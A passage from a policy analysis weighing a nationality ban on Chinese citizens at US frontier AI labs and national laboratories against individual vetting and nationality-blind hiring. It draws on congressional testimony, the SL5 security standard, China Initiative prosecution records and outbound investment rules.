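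These waivers are hard to reconcile with the claim that vetting cannot detect coercion. A Secretary who admitted Wei would rely on the kind of investigation the senators call inadequate. Advocates could reply that few people would be considered for waivers, so investigators could examine each more thoroughly, and that a default ban puts the burden of proof on the applicant. But that argument is about capacity, and it supports admitting fewer people more than it supports admitting none.

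An earlier version of the ban passed the Senate Intelligence Committee 17–0 in 2024, but Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. Cotton's office said in June 2026 that Democrats on the energy committee were blocking the GATE Act. Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the House version that August.

The figures for Chinese citizens at the laboratories measure different things:

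- In fiscal year 2023 the laboratories granted access to about 40,000 foreign citizens, of whom more than 8,000 were Chinese or Russian. Ambrose noted that many presumably came to use scientific equipment that the department makes available to outside researchers.
- In fiscal year 2025 the department recorded about 1,900 short visits and 1,300 long research assignments by Chinese nationals, and about 2,100 in formal employment. Chinese nationals also used the laboratories' shared facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely.

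Cotton and Lee published the 2025 figures in a letter to the Energy Department, reproduced in *Cotton, Lee to Wright* (2026), a release from Cotton's office. They do not explain whether the categories overlap or include permanent residents, so readers cannot tell from the figures whether access has risen or fallen since fiscal year 2024, when the department approved about 3,200 Chinese nationals.

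The January 2026 letter focused on a narrower concern, the Genesis Mission. President Trump had ordered the Energy Department in November 2025 to build a joint AI and supercomputing platform for research, and the senators feared that Chinese scientists at the laboratories would compromise it. Their request went further than Cotton's own bill. He had said at the 2025 hearing that he was not talking about naturalised citizens or permanent residents, but the letter makes no exception for permanent residents. In it, the senators object that the official count leaves out "likely hundreds, perhaps thousands" of them.

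In June, Cotton and Lee wrote that the department had not substantially reduced the access. They asked whether it would limit Chinese participation even in unclassified research, and if not, why not.

### What witnesses asked for at private labs

The 2026 congressional testimony on frontier labs contains strong warnings about insiders, but the main witnesses recommended other measures than a ban.

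At a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July, Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that Chinese intelligence officers would now be looking at frontier AI companies. H.R. McMaster, Trump's former national security adviser, said that counterintelligence had lagged far behind the threat. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), Defense One's report on the hearing, noted that the White House had told security agencies to help protect AI but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it had created for quantum research.

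David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the same committee that the labs are private companies whose capabilities are national assets. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, he recommended a lasting security agreement between the government and the labs. The government would give the labs classified warnings, help them with vetting and investigations, and coordinate with them quickly after an incident. The labs would meet serious standards for privileged access, monitoring, outside suppliers and incident response.

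Feith wanted security teams to look at insiders' conduct, undisclosed affiliations and unusual activity while protecting civil liberties and openness. He did not propose a nationality test.

Mahmood came closer to the case for a ban, because he combined the 38% figure with the National Intelligence Law and called compromised insiders a major threat. His recommendations went elsewhere:

- a task force against distillation
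- protection for employees who report security weaknesses
- minimum security standards that the Pentagon could impose on every large AI developer, including those without military contracts
- voluntary exercises in which the National Security Agency would test the labs' defences, including against insiders
- a formal intelligence estimate of Chinese progress in AI
- $50 million to $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's AI testing centre
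- legal authority and funding for a State Department bureau that studies emerging threats

As of early December 2026, no bill or formal proposal to bar Chinese nationals from private frontier labs was known in Congress. *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (WLRN, 2026), a September survey of pending legislation, covered bills on outside audits, emergency shutdown, autonomous AI agents and a ban on superintelligence, but no limits on whom a lab may employ. The closest proposals are the Banks and Gillibrand reporting bill and the abandoned idea of keeping foreign staff away from unreleased models.

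### From government laboratories to private companies

The argument for extending the laboratory model is that secrets should have the same protection wherever they are held. If Congress keeps Chinese citizens out of the restricted areas at Los Alamos, and a San Francisco company now holds technology of comparable military importance, it seems odd for the rule to depend on whether the government or a company owns the lab. Feith noted that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project even though it was hidden in the New Mexico desert. Frontier labs are more exposed because their employees travel, change jobs and publish.

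Opponents of the extension can reply that such a rule would work differently at labs the government does not own. The government owns nearly all the national laboratories, pays for most of their research and can set terms for entry, and the Energy Secretary decides on exceptions. To apply the rule to a private lab, the government would have to either give an official the power to overrule the company's hiring or make the rule a condition of government contracts, which would not bind a lab that did without them.

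Frontier labs also differ from the weapons laboratories in security clearance. Staff who do classified work at the weapons laboratories have gone through long background investigations, and the department has counterintelligence officers on site, so the nationality rule adds to an existing system. Most employees of frontier labs have no clearance, so a ban there would remove Chinese citizens without improving the vetting of their colleagues, including Jun and foreigners from other countries.

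The ban would also be harder to limit to certain parts of an AI company. Livermore can separate its weapons work from its basic research, but Mahmood concedes that many engineers, researchers and support staff at an AI company need access to its trade secrets.

The workforces also differ. Many of the Chinese citizens at the national laboratories are visitors, or researchers on assignment from other institutions, so the laboratories could exclude them without losing their own staff. The Chinese citizens at frontier labs are employees, and if Mahmood's estimate is even roughly right, they include a large share of the leading researchers.

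## The case for vetting individuals instead

Supporters of individual vetting agree with supporters of a ban that foreign intelligence services want the labs' secrets and that an employee may be the easiest way to get them. But they think citizenship is a poor guide to which employee will leak. A nationality rule removes many people who would never leak, and it misses spies who hold a permitted passport or use false documents to pass as American. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) describe North Korean operatives who got American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images.

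Khawam and Schnabel give the fullest version of this argument in Just Security. They want labs to judge each foreign employee by their contacts and conduct, and to vet more closely those who could do more damage. They base the scheme on rules that other industries already follow.

### A technology control plan

Advocates of individual vetting start with the technology control plan, a company's written procedures for who may reach export-controlled technology and under what safeguards. Defence contractors, chipmakers and research universities have used these plans for decades to employ foreigners without breaking the deemed-export rule. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

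Labs would have to change the information security element most. An aerospace company logs who opens its controlled drawings, but an AI model may be able to produce such a drawing on request without holding a copy. An earlier article in Just Security argued that frontier models can probably already generate technical information that the arms regulations restrict. Khawam and Schnabel therefore want labs to log what employees type into internal models and what the models return. The logs would deter misuse, help detect violations and give the lab a record if it had to report one to the government.

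Logging would catch an employee who asked a model for a missile component, but not one who leaked information in conversation, which advocates of a ban fear most.

### What the lab checks at each level

Khawam and Schnabel propose three tiers of vetting. The first is a basic status and watch-list check. The second is a review of "substantive contacts" abroad, and includes people who test models for weapons or hacking abilities. The third applies the closest scrutiny to the few who can move raw weights and to people who can disable a model's safeguards.

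The substantive contacts test comes from the State Department's arms-export regulations, in a section published as eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*. Officials wrote it for foreign companies that receive American defence technology and employ people from third countries. Such a company can share unclassified technology with those employees if their host government has cleared them. Otherwise it must have them sign a non-disclosure agreement and screen them for ties to restricted countries, including:

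- regular travel there
- recent or continuing contact with agents, brokers or citizens of the country
- business relationships, a home, or a salary there
- continued allegiance to the country, or other conduct that suggests a risk of passing technology on

Under this rule, nationality alone does not disqualify anyone. Khawam and Schnabel cite that principle but do not mention the presumption that comes with it. If an employee has substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries, including China, the company must presume a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise. A lab that copied the rule word for word would start with a presumption against almost anyone who keeps in touch with family in China.

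For the most sensitive jobs, Khawam and Schnabel borrow from Security Executive Agent Directive 4, the guidelines that officials use to decide security clearances. The directive has 13 headings, from criminal conduct to the handling of protected information, and they single out three of its concerns. Foreign influence covers relatives or interests abroad that someone could use to apply pressure. Foreign preference covers conduct that favours another country over the United States. Financial vulnerability covers debts or other money problems that could make a bribe tempting.

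Officials weigh these factors together, so a relative abroad does not automatically lead to refusal. They consider how close the relationship is, which country the relative lives in and how strong the applicant's ties to the United States are. A lab would add a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting for changes in a person's circumstances after the first decision.

### One engineer, three jobs

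Suppose Wei, the Chinese citizen on a work visa, grew up in Shanghai and his parents still live there. He calls them every Sunday and flies home once a year. He owns nothing in China and nobody there pays him.

**Billing engineer.** Wei applies to maintain the payment system for the lab's chatbot. The lab confirms his immigration status, finds no match on the watch lists and hires him. It does not need to ask about his parents because his account cannot access unreleased models.

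Wei applies for a job as a model researcher, improving the lab's next model and querying it all day. A reviewer asks about his travel, contacts, property and income. Under the strict wording of the arms rule, his Sunday calls would probably count against him. Khawam and Schnabel want the decision to rest on a person's contacts and conduct as a whole, and under that approach the lab would probably approve him and log his work.

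The arms-export rules would still keep a Chinese national out of some weapons-related tests. If part of his job would expose him to technology the Commerce Department controls, the lab would have to apply for a licence for him alone and submit his résumé. It would have to keep him off that part of the work until officials decided, and they could attach conditions to an approval. The department's rules exempt some technology for citizens of partner countries, but Chinese nationals have no comparable exemption.

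Wei applies to run the storage system that holds the model's weights. His finances are sound and his record is clean, so the decision depends on his parents, whom an officer in Shanghai could visit at any time. Khawam and Schnabel do not say how to decide such a case, but a cautious reviewer would probably refuse him.

Wei would have lost all three jobs under a ban, but under this scheme he would probably lose one and part of another. Jun, the naturalised American with parents in Chengdu, presents the same risk in the third job. But he is not a foreign person, so a lab that vetted only the people export law covers would never ask him about it. It would not have asked the Saudi engineer arrested at OpenAI either, who has a green card. The argument for judging people by conduct rather than citizenship therefore implies vetting everyone in a sensitive job, which is more than export law requires.

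### Security measures for the whole staff

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, has argued that basic security should come first. Accounts from OpenAI support his view. In NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, five people familiar with the company's practices said that anyone who could access its code could also see the technical details of many of its projects. Some employees had raised security concerns with top executives and the board before ChatGPT came out in 2022.

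Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and foreign states. One of NDTV's sources said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

The basic remedy is need-to-know access, under which employees see only what their work requires, even if they have passed every check. It limits what both Wei and Grace, the colleague born in Ohio, could reveal. It is also one of the few measures that protect ideas as well as files. RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, points out that ideas are spread across code, documents and messages as well as people's heads.

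Weights are easier to protect because they are very large files. A lab can require two people to approve any operation on them, and it can physically limit how fast data leaves the machines that store the weights. Copying a two-terabyte model at 10 megabits a second would take a thief more than 18 days. An insider could still carry out a disk, so the limit works only if the lab also controls the building.

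Labs can also sweep meeting rooms for hidden recorders and teach employees how spies approach people. OpenAI's training includes a scenario in which a spy with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and asks about work, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. Anthropic and Google have given employees similar warnings.

Gekker and colleagues write that AI labs often don't learn of an attack on another company until someone tries it on them, and that they have little access to classified warnings. They propose a centre for sharing threat information, like those that banks and energy companies use. The labs are also hiring their own counter-intelligence specialists. Revelio Labs, which tracks job postings, called this hiring new at frontier AI firms, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*.

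### The SL5 standard

The most detailed personnel plan for the labs comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. "SL5" means Security Level 5, the highest level on a scale that RAND published in 2024. Defences at this level could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states, which might involve 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to it. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

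The draft puts every job on one of five sensitivity levels, according to what the job gives access to and not the holder's citizenship. All employees fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the form that applicants for government clearances complete. The obligations grow with the level:

| Level | Additional checks | Obligations in the access agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, starting with basic company access | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Confidentiality and consent to monitoring |
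| 3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and with referees | Giving notice of travel; accepting two-person approval |
| 5, custody of the weights | The same interviews and the closest monitoring | Special custody rules; restrictions after leaving the company |

The lab would rescreen people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. A warning sign or a promotion to a more sensitive job would also trigger a new check. Only people at level 5 could enter the most protected areas unescorted, and two of them would have to be present at all times. Those areas would have soundproofed walls and no wireless devices.

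Thiergart and colleagues call this the closest that private companies can feasibly get to a government clearance. They also write that private vetting is inherently limited, and they use the two-person rule partly to make up for that. They have not settled how to screen people who are not American citizens to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California. Both questions matter a great deal for Chinese employees.

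### What the government could add

An ordinary commercial background check covers criminal records and past employment. Gekker and colleagues point out that it can't show whether someone has contacts with a foreign intelligence service or could be blackmailed. A government investigation also covers finances, foreign travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, and lying to investigators can be a crime.

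They suggest two ways to bring that capacity to the labs. The government could extend security clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs, or it could run selected parts of the investigation, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. Only the second would help Wei. DCSA, the Pentagon agency that handles clearances, states in *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* that non-US citizens do not qualify for one. The Limited Access Authorization, the exception that Harris and Harris wanted to use more widely, goes no higher than the Secret level and ends with the project it was issued for. If labs required a clearance for sensitive work, they would exclude nearly all foreigners, including Lian, who has a green card.

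President Trump created a way for labs to get the lighter kind of help in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, shared threat intelligence and joint tests of the companies' defences. The agencies had to offer partnerships, but not help with vetting, and no lab had to accept.

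The deadline for forming the partnerships passed in early October. As of early December 2026, no agency or lab was publicly known to have used the vetting clause, though such work could easily be going on in private.

Khawam and Schnabel think the government could keep the sensitive intelligence and send the lab only a recommendation about access. The lab would then not have to hold classified files on its own staff. But Wei would have little chance to answer a recommendation against him, since neither he nor his employer would know the reasons.

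### Objections and replies

Screening people again every year or so only partly answers the objection that pressure may begin after the first check. It can catch signs that leave a trace, such as sudden debts or unexplained travel, but a state security officer's quiet visit to an employee's mother leaves none. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) acknowledges that foreign agents are hard to catch and that even world-class personnel security cannot remove the risk.

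Supporters of vetting can still try to make it safer for Wei to report the visit. Tom Lyons is a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies counter economic espionage. His *Written Testimony* (Lyons, 2026) to the Senate Judiciary Committee proposes letting a Chinese researcher under pressure report it, cooperate and receive protection instead of prosecution. It also suggests immigration benefits for people who expose recruitment networks. This could work only if the lab did not punish Wei for coming forward. The lab could, for example, move him to less sensitive work and keep him on.

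But protecting Wei would not protect his mother, and some people would stay silent for that reason. Need-to-know access would limit how much a silent employee could give away. Advocates of a ban are right that vetting does not remove this risk for researchers who carry valuable ideas in their heads. Whether it justifies excluding all Chinese nationals depends on how often such coercion happens, and nobody has published a reliable figure.

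Another weakness of vetting is that checks inside China may reveal little. An American investigator cannot rely on Chinese records or count on a former employer in Shanghai to speak freely. If someone has lived in the United States for ten years, the investigator can check their American bank records and interview their colleagues and landlords. Someone who arrived last year has almost no such history, and a lab could reasonably keep that person out of the most sensitive jobs until it knows more. It would have the same difficulty with recent arrivals from many other countries.

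California law also complicates vetting, since most frontier labs are headquartered there. The state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm to investigate a candidate's background. The employer must tell the candidate in writing the nature and scope of the inquiry and get written permission, and the candidate can ask for a copy of the report. Lyons told the senators that this in effect prevents companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counter-intelligence assessment should not go to the person it assesses. He wants Congress to override the law so that technology companies can run these checks.

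Khawam and Schnabel would override only the procedural requirements, and only for defined sensitive AI jobs. The right to a copy of the report helps protect candidates from investigators' mistakes. Many people in China share the same name, especially when it is written in the Latin alphabet, and a candidate who never sees the report cannot point out that it describes someone else. Congress could allow intelligence sources to be withheld and still require that candidates be told which facts counted against them, but none of these proposals includes that compromise.

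Tiers could also become a ban in practice. The second level would cover much of the research staff. If reviewers applied the arms regulations' presumption there, they would turn away most Chinese nationals without anyone announcing a policy. Managers might also stop interviewing candidates whose licences could take months. In 2024, when Google and OpenAI were reportedly screening staff more tightly, the Financial Times noted concerns about growing xenophobia at technology companies, according to PYMNTS' *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*.

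Khawam and Schnabel propose that the government publish a clear framework, so that labs do not have to guess what officials will tolerate and refuse people as a precaution. Gekker and colleagues also see a commercial reason for restraint, because overly strict personnel rules slow research and put off the best candidates. Neither a framework nor commercial restraint would reveal a hidden ban. To detect one, a lab would have to record how many people it refuses at each level, their nationalities and the reasons, and let someone outside the security team examine the results.

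## The case for hiring without regard to nationality

Under individual vetting, Wei, the Chinese citizen on the imagined research team, would still face questions about his family and travel that most of his colleagues would not. Some critics think a lab should not treat nationality as a warning sign at all. They want employers to hire without regard to it and to base access on people's conduct and what their jobs require.

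Civil-rights groups make this case most fully. John C. Yang, head of Asian Americans Advancing Justice | AAJC, submitted *Testimony of John C. Yang* (2026) to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in June. He accepts that Chinese espionage is a real threat that Congress should confront, but he wants investigators to use tools "calibrated to conduct, not ancestry".

University groups have made a similar argument about student visas. In March 2025 Representative Riley Moore, a West Virginia Republican, introduced a bill to deny student visas to all Chinese nationals. NAFSA, an association of international educators, and the Asian American Scholar Forum opposed it, according to Chemistry World. NAFSA's chief executive said that cutting educational ties with China would also hurt American citizens of Asian descent.

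The AI researcher Susan Zhang wrote in June 2026 of a "bamboo ceiling", a common phrase for the unofficial barriers that keep Asian Americans out of senior jobs. The campaigning groups have mostly worked on prosecutions, visas and universities, so most of their evidence comes from outside AI companies.

### Judging people by birth

Wei acquired his citizenship at birth. Employees can comply with most security rules by doing something such as reporting a foreign contact, clearing a debt or giving up a second job. Under a nationality bar, Wei could comply only by becoming a citizen of another country, which takes years. Critics see the bar as penalising him for what other people have done, or for what someone might force him to do.

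They object to some milder measures for the same reason. On 30 April 2026, Senator Jim Banks asked AI labs how many Chinese nationals they employed and how many of those could access model weights (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Counting employees doesn't exclude anyone, but a company that expects to be asked again has a reason to keep the number low, which it could do by quietly interviewing fewer Chinese candidates.

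### From Chinese citizens to Chinese Americans

Colleagues rarely know what passport someone holds. If a lab treats Chinese nationals as a security risk, some of its staff will probably suspect anyone with a Chinese name, including naturalised and US-born Americans.

Yang writes that critics have questioned the loyalty of Judy Chu, a member of Congress from California, because of her advocacy for Chinese Americans, and of Dominic Ng, the American chief executive of East West Bank. The Asian American Foundation found that one in five American adults considered Chinese Americans a threat to society, according to NextShark's *Trump's crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*. This evidence suggests that many people fail to separate citizenship from descent, though it doesn't prove that rules about citizenship cause suspicion of Chinese Americans, which goes back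 to the nineteenth century.

The argument for barring Chinese nationals makes it harder to distrust them without also distrusting Chinese Americans. Pressure on relatives in China could influence a Chinese American as easily as a Chinese national, so anyone who accepts the argument has grounds to distrust Chinese Americans with family there too, even without prejudice against them.

Officials can also widen a rule after writing it. In December 2025 the Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small firms, said that foreigners other than Chinese citizens could own up to 5% of a borrower. From March 2026 it required every owner to be an American citizen or national living in the United States, which also excluded permanent residents such as Lian.

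### The people Beijing threatens

Some of the Chinese citizens most exposed to Beijing's pressure left the country because of it. In a 2022 speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Matthew Olsen, then the Justice Department's head of national security, gave the example of Operation Fox Hunt, in which Chinese officials tried to force certain Chinese nationals abroad to return (Olsen, 2022). Prosecutors alleged that operatives threatened one man's daughter on social media and brought his elderly father from China to warn him that the family would suffer if he stayed.

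A bar based on citizenship would treat a dissident the same as a researcher sponsored by the Communist Party. Export law exempts people with refugee or asylum protection, but the total ban that Republican senators requested for the national laboratories, as worded, would not exempt them.

This is a strong argument about blame but a weaker one about risk, because an officer who threatens a dissident's father may get what he wants even if the dissident hates the government.

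### Whether suspicion makes a lab less safe

Critics also argue that suspicion harms security, because labs often depend on employees to report approaches from foreign intelligence officers. Employees will be less willing to report an approach if they expect to become suspects.

Yang's account of Sherry Chen, a Chinese American hydrologist at the National Weather Service, helps explain the fear. Investigators asked when she had last seen a former classmate from China. She said she thought it was 2011, but it was 2012. Prosecutors charged her with making a false statement and later dropped all the charges against her, but the Commerce Department still moved to dismiss her. An employee who knows that story may decide not to mention a dinner that could look suspicious.

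Olsen made a similar point about the Justice Department, saying that a loss of trust could harm national security by alienating the communities Beijing targets. A former White House research-security official went further, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* that Beijing had exploited failed prosecutions to divide the government from academics and Asian Americans.

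The same article cites the case of Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The United States deported him in the 1950s because officials feared he supported the Chinese Communist Party, and he went on to build China's ballistic missile programme. Qian was exceptional, so his case is weak evidence of how often excluded researchers would end up helping China.

### The China Initiative, 2018 to 2022

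Critics take most of their evidence from the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018 to counter economic espionage and trade-secret theft for the benefit of the Chinese government. Christopher Wray, then FBI director, defended it by warning about "non-traditional collectors" such as researchers and graduate students, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021). In 2020 the department told all 94 US attorney's districts to bring cases. Yang objects that officials had no apparent reason to believe such crimes were happening in every district.

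*Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese* (Yu, 2024) reports that prosecutors charged 148 people under the China Initiative. No single source gives the outcome for all of them, so the main figures come from separate counts. The China Project's *Calls to end 'China Initiative' intensify after Anming Hu acquittal* gives some of these figures and reports that none of the academic cases produced evidence of economic espionage or stolen intellectual property.

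| Cases counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants in the department's press releases, 2018 to 2021 | Almost 90% were of Asian descent | Yang |
| 77 cases in a 2021 survey | 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act | Yang |
| Prosecutions of people at academic institutions, to September 2021 | 12 prosecutions, 4 convictions | Los Angeles Times |
| Espionage and trade-secret prosecutions outside academia, to September 2021 | 16 prosecutions, 4 convictions | The China Project |

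The conviction figures are not final because some cases were still open in September 2021. That December, a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, over his concealed links to a Chinese recruitment programme. But the department had dropped five visa-fraud cases that summer. Yang describes most of the cases without espionage charges as disputes over research paperwork, such as a Chinese affiliation left off a form.

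The 90% figure does not prove bias by itself, since a programme aimed at the Chinese government's agents would probably find many Chinese suspects even if it treated everyone alike. Conviction rates are a better test, because if prosecutors require equally strong evidence against everyone, their cases should fail about equally often for each group.

Andrew Kim, a lawyer, examined economic espionage cases from 1996 to 2020 for the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans. He found that people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to be charged and significantly less likely to be convicted, according to MIT Technology Review. This suggests that prosecutors charged them on weaker evidence, but it could also be that spying for a state is harder to prove in open court than ordinary theft.

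Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, was one of the people whose case collapsed. Federal agents arrested him in January 2021, and prosecutors said he had not sufficiently disclosed his ties to China in grant applications. They charged him with wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false statement to a federal agent, but not with espionage. MIT paid his legal costs, and more than 170 of its professors signed a letter supporting him, according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022). The court dismissed all the charges on 20 January 2022. "You're treated like a spy," Chen said of the experience. He is a naturalised American citizen, so a rule against Chinese nationals would not have applied to him.

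Other defendants had less help. The University of Tennessee fired Anming Hu after his arrest in February 2020 and took him back only after a judge threw out the charges. Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, borrowed hundreds of thousands of dollars for legal fees from relatives in China and members of his church, according to Freedom House, which is often critical of Beijing. His debt to relatives in China could count against him in a later security review.

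### Ending the initiative, and attempts to revive it

Olsen ended the initiative in February 2022, after a review he had begun soon after taking office the previous November. He said genuine security concerns had driven the department's work, and he did not say its investigators were biased. But he thought grouping cases under a China label had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. Scientists had also told officials that the grant cases were creating a climate of fear.

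His replacement strategy covered all hostile states. The department's National Security Division would supervise academic cases more closely and consider whether a civil or administrative penalty was enough.

Republicans in Congress have tried several times to bring back the China Initiative. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34–28 for a spending package with an accompanying report directing the Justice Department to restore it, according to NextShark's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*. After 82 civil-rights and Asian American organisations objected, lawmakers removed the language in January 2026.

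A separate U.S. House bill that is still pending, the *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2026), would create a "CCP Initiative" in the Justice Department for six years, with its own budget. The House Judiciary Committee approved it 14 to 9 in March, and it reached the House calendar in June, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

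The bill targets people and companies based in China and those acting as their agents, regardless of nationality. But it also calls for a strategy on "nontraditional collectors", including researchers in laboratories and universities. Yang says investigators used that term overwhelmingly for people of Chinese descent.

Some lawyers think the old programme has already returned without its name. *'China Initiative 2.0'* (Seth, 2026) reports that Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, told a panel in June 2026 that he was seeing a "large uptick" in investigations of researchers linked to China, most of which had not led to charges. Another lawyer on the panel said the authorities were relying more on civil enforcement, which attracts less attention. In November the FBI reported 75 China-related arrests under its current leadership and open economic espionage investigations in all 55 of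 its field offices, according to Outlook India's *US Indicts Chinese Woman Accused Of Gathering Intelligence For Beijing* (2026). The bureau's figures don't show how many of those arrested were researchers or how many have been convicted.

### Bias in university careers

Prosecutions affect few people directly, but bias in hiring could affect many more. In *Bimodal Bias against Chinese Scientists in the American Academy*, Cook (2026) looked for such bias among professors at the top 100 American departments in each of sociology, economics, physics and chemistry. Cook linked the professors' CVs to a database of publications, then compared how often other researchers had cited Chinese and non-Chinese professors of the same sex who had started at similar times and worked at universities of similar rank.

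Citations are a rough measure of quality. If Chinese scientists needed more citations than other scientists to get jobs at equally ranked universities, that would suggest hiring committees held them to a higher standard.

The study found that Chinese men had more citations than comparable non-Chinese men in similar jobs, while Chinese women had fewer than comparable non-Chinese women. Chinese women also made up a much larger share of female professors than Chinese men did of male professors.

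Anti-Chinese prejudice alone doesn't explain that split, and neither does the theory that women from ethnic minorities suffer ethnic and sex discrimination at once. Fear of espionage might count against men more than women, but the study was not designed to test that. It also covers only people who got professorships, not those whom universities rejected or scientists who went into industry. It gives some support to the claim that Chinese men must meet a higher standard in American science, but it can't show whether AI labs impose one.

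### What advocates of a bar reply

Advocates can answer that limiting access to one kind of workplace doesn't accuse anyone. Most American security clearances require citizenship, and few people would think officials suspect a Canadian of spying because she is ineligible. Wei could still work almost anywhere else in American technology. The comparison fits a rule that admits only American citizens better than one that admits the Canadian and excludes Wei, because the second rule singles out his country as the danger.

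They can also point out that the government already makes such judgments through security clearances and its policy of refusing arms-export licences for Chinese nationals. Splice Today's *America's AI Boom Comes With a National Security Question* complains that frontier AI work has no equivalent of a clearance, and says no leading Chinese lab would let an American engineer lead its model training. But clearance reviewers weigh foreign ties alongside everything else about a person, as individual vetting would. The arms-export policy is a closer precedent for a bar, but it covers a much narrower range of work.

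The failed prosecutions do not settle whether a bar is justified either. Prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while an employer can reasonably withhold a secret on much weaker evidence. When Olsen ended the initiative, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, protested in a letter (Grassley, 2022) that 80% of the department's economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. Kim's study found that just under half of cases involved secrets meant to benefit China. The two figures may count different cases, because the Economic Espionage Act also covers thefts that help no government. Both describe who would benefit from the theft, not the thief's nationality.

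Finally, advocates can argue that a published rule would be fairer than hidden suspicion. A manager who distrusts Wei may pass him over for a project without telling him why. Under a written rule, Wei would know of any restrictions before he took the job, and he could apply for a waiver if the rule allowed them. Congress and the courts could also examine the rule.

That is a reasonable complaint about informal discrimination, but those who want hiring without regard to nationality oppose that too. A bar would also leave Jun and Grace in the lab, and Lian too if it exempted permanent residents. Their colleagues might trust them more because they believed the rule had dealt with the danger, or less because the company had officially named China as its source. The three nuclear weapons laboratories have had such a rule since April 2025, so a survey of their Chinese American staff could help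 show which reaction is more common.

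## The case for cutting financial ties, and the rules that already do so

Restrictions on capital avoid much of the dispute about judging people by birth, because they do not decide who may hold a job. But lawmakers still have to choose which investments to restrict. A venture capitalist who joins the board of a Hangzhou start-up and a teacher whose pension fund holds Alibaba shares both have money in Chinese AI, but they help the companies in different ways.

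### What American investors provide

Advocates first argue that outside funding lets a company that trains large models start sooner, because the company must pay for computing and researchers long before it earns much.

Supporters also think leading American investors provide help that other sources of money cannot easily match. A partner at a well-known California fund can advise founders on management, introduce them to customers and help them recruit, and the fund's name reassures later investors. The Treasury Department built its investment rules around this idea, aiming them at deals that "present a likelihood of conveying both capital and intangible benefits", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026).

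Advocates also argue that investing in Chinese AI firms can help the Chinese military, even if the firms don't build weapons. A model that drafts emails can also summarise intercepted messages, and an investor cannot confine the money to civilian uses. Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion encourages companies and universities to share technology with the armed forces. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu, which both develop large AI models, to its list of Chinese military companies, according to Mondaq's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities To The 1260H List* (2026). Alibaba has denied being a Chinese military company.

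Some advocates also make a moral argument. American savers often own Chinese technology shares through index funds without having chosen them, and these advocates think nobody's retirement account should finance a military rival, even if the money makes no difference to the rival's progress.

The two kinds of argument call for different rules. Restricting private deals is enough if the harm comes from the advice and contacts that investors provide. But if savers should not finance a rival at all, the law has to cover listed shares, the only Chinese investments most savers hold. American law mostly restricts private deals and leaves purchases of listed shares unrestricted.

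### What opponents reply

Opponents of wider bans answer that a passive investor supplies only money, which others can supply too. If an American fund sells its Alibaba shares, an investor in Hong Kong or Abu Dhabi can buy them. This argument is good for trading in existing shares but weaker for a start-up's early funding rounds, where the choice of investor matters more.

They also argue that a stake brings information. A director sees a company's accounts, hiring plans and technical problems. The government also learns from investors, who must report some deals to the Treasury. The Treasury received roughly 100 reports in about 21 months, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). It keeps them confidential, so outsiders can't judge how useful they are. Advocates of cutting ties can reply that a director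 also advises the company.

Broad bans also cost investors, who lose returns and pay lawyers to check each deal. The Investment Company Institute, which represents American fund managers, has asked the Treasury for "clear, predictable, and operationally feasible rules", according to FindKnowDo's *ICI Urges Treasury to Refine Outbound Investment Rules*.

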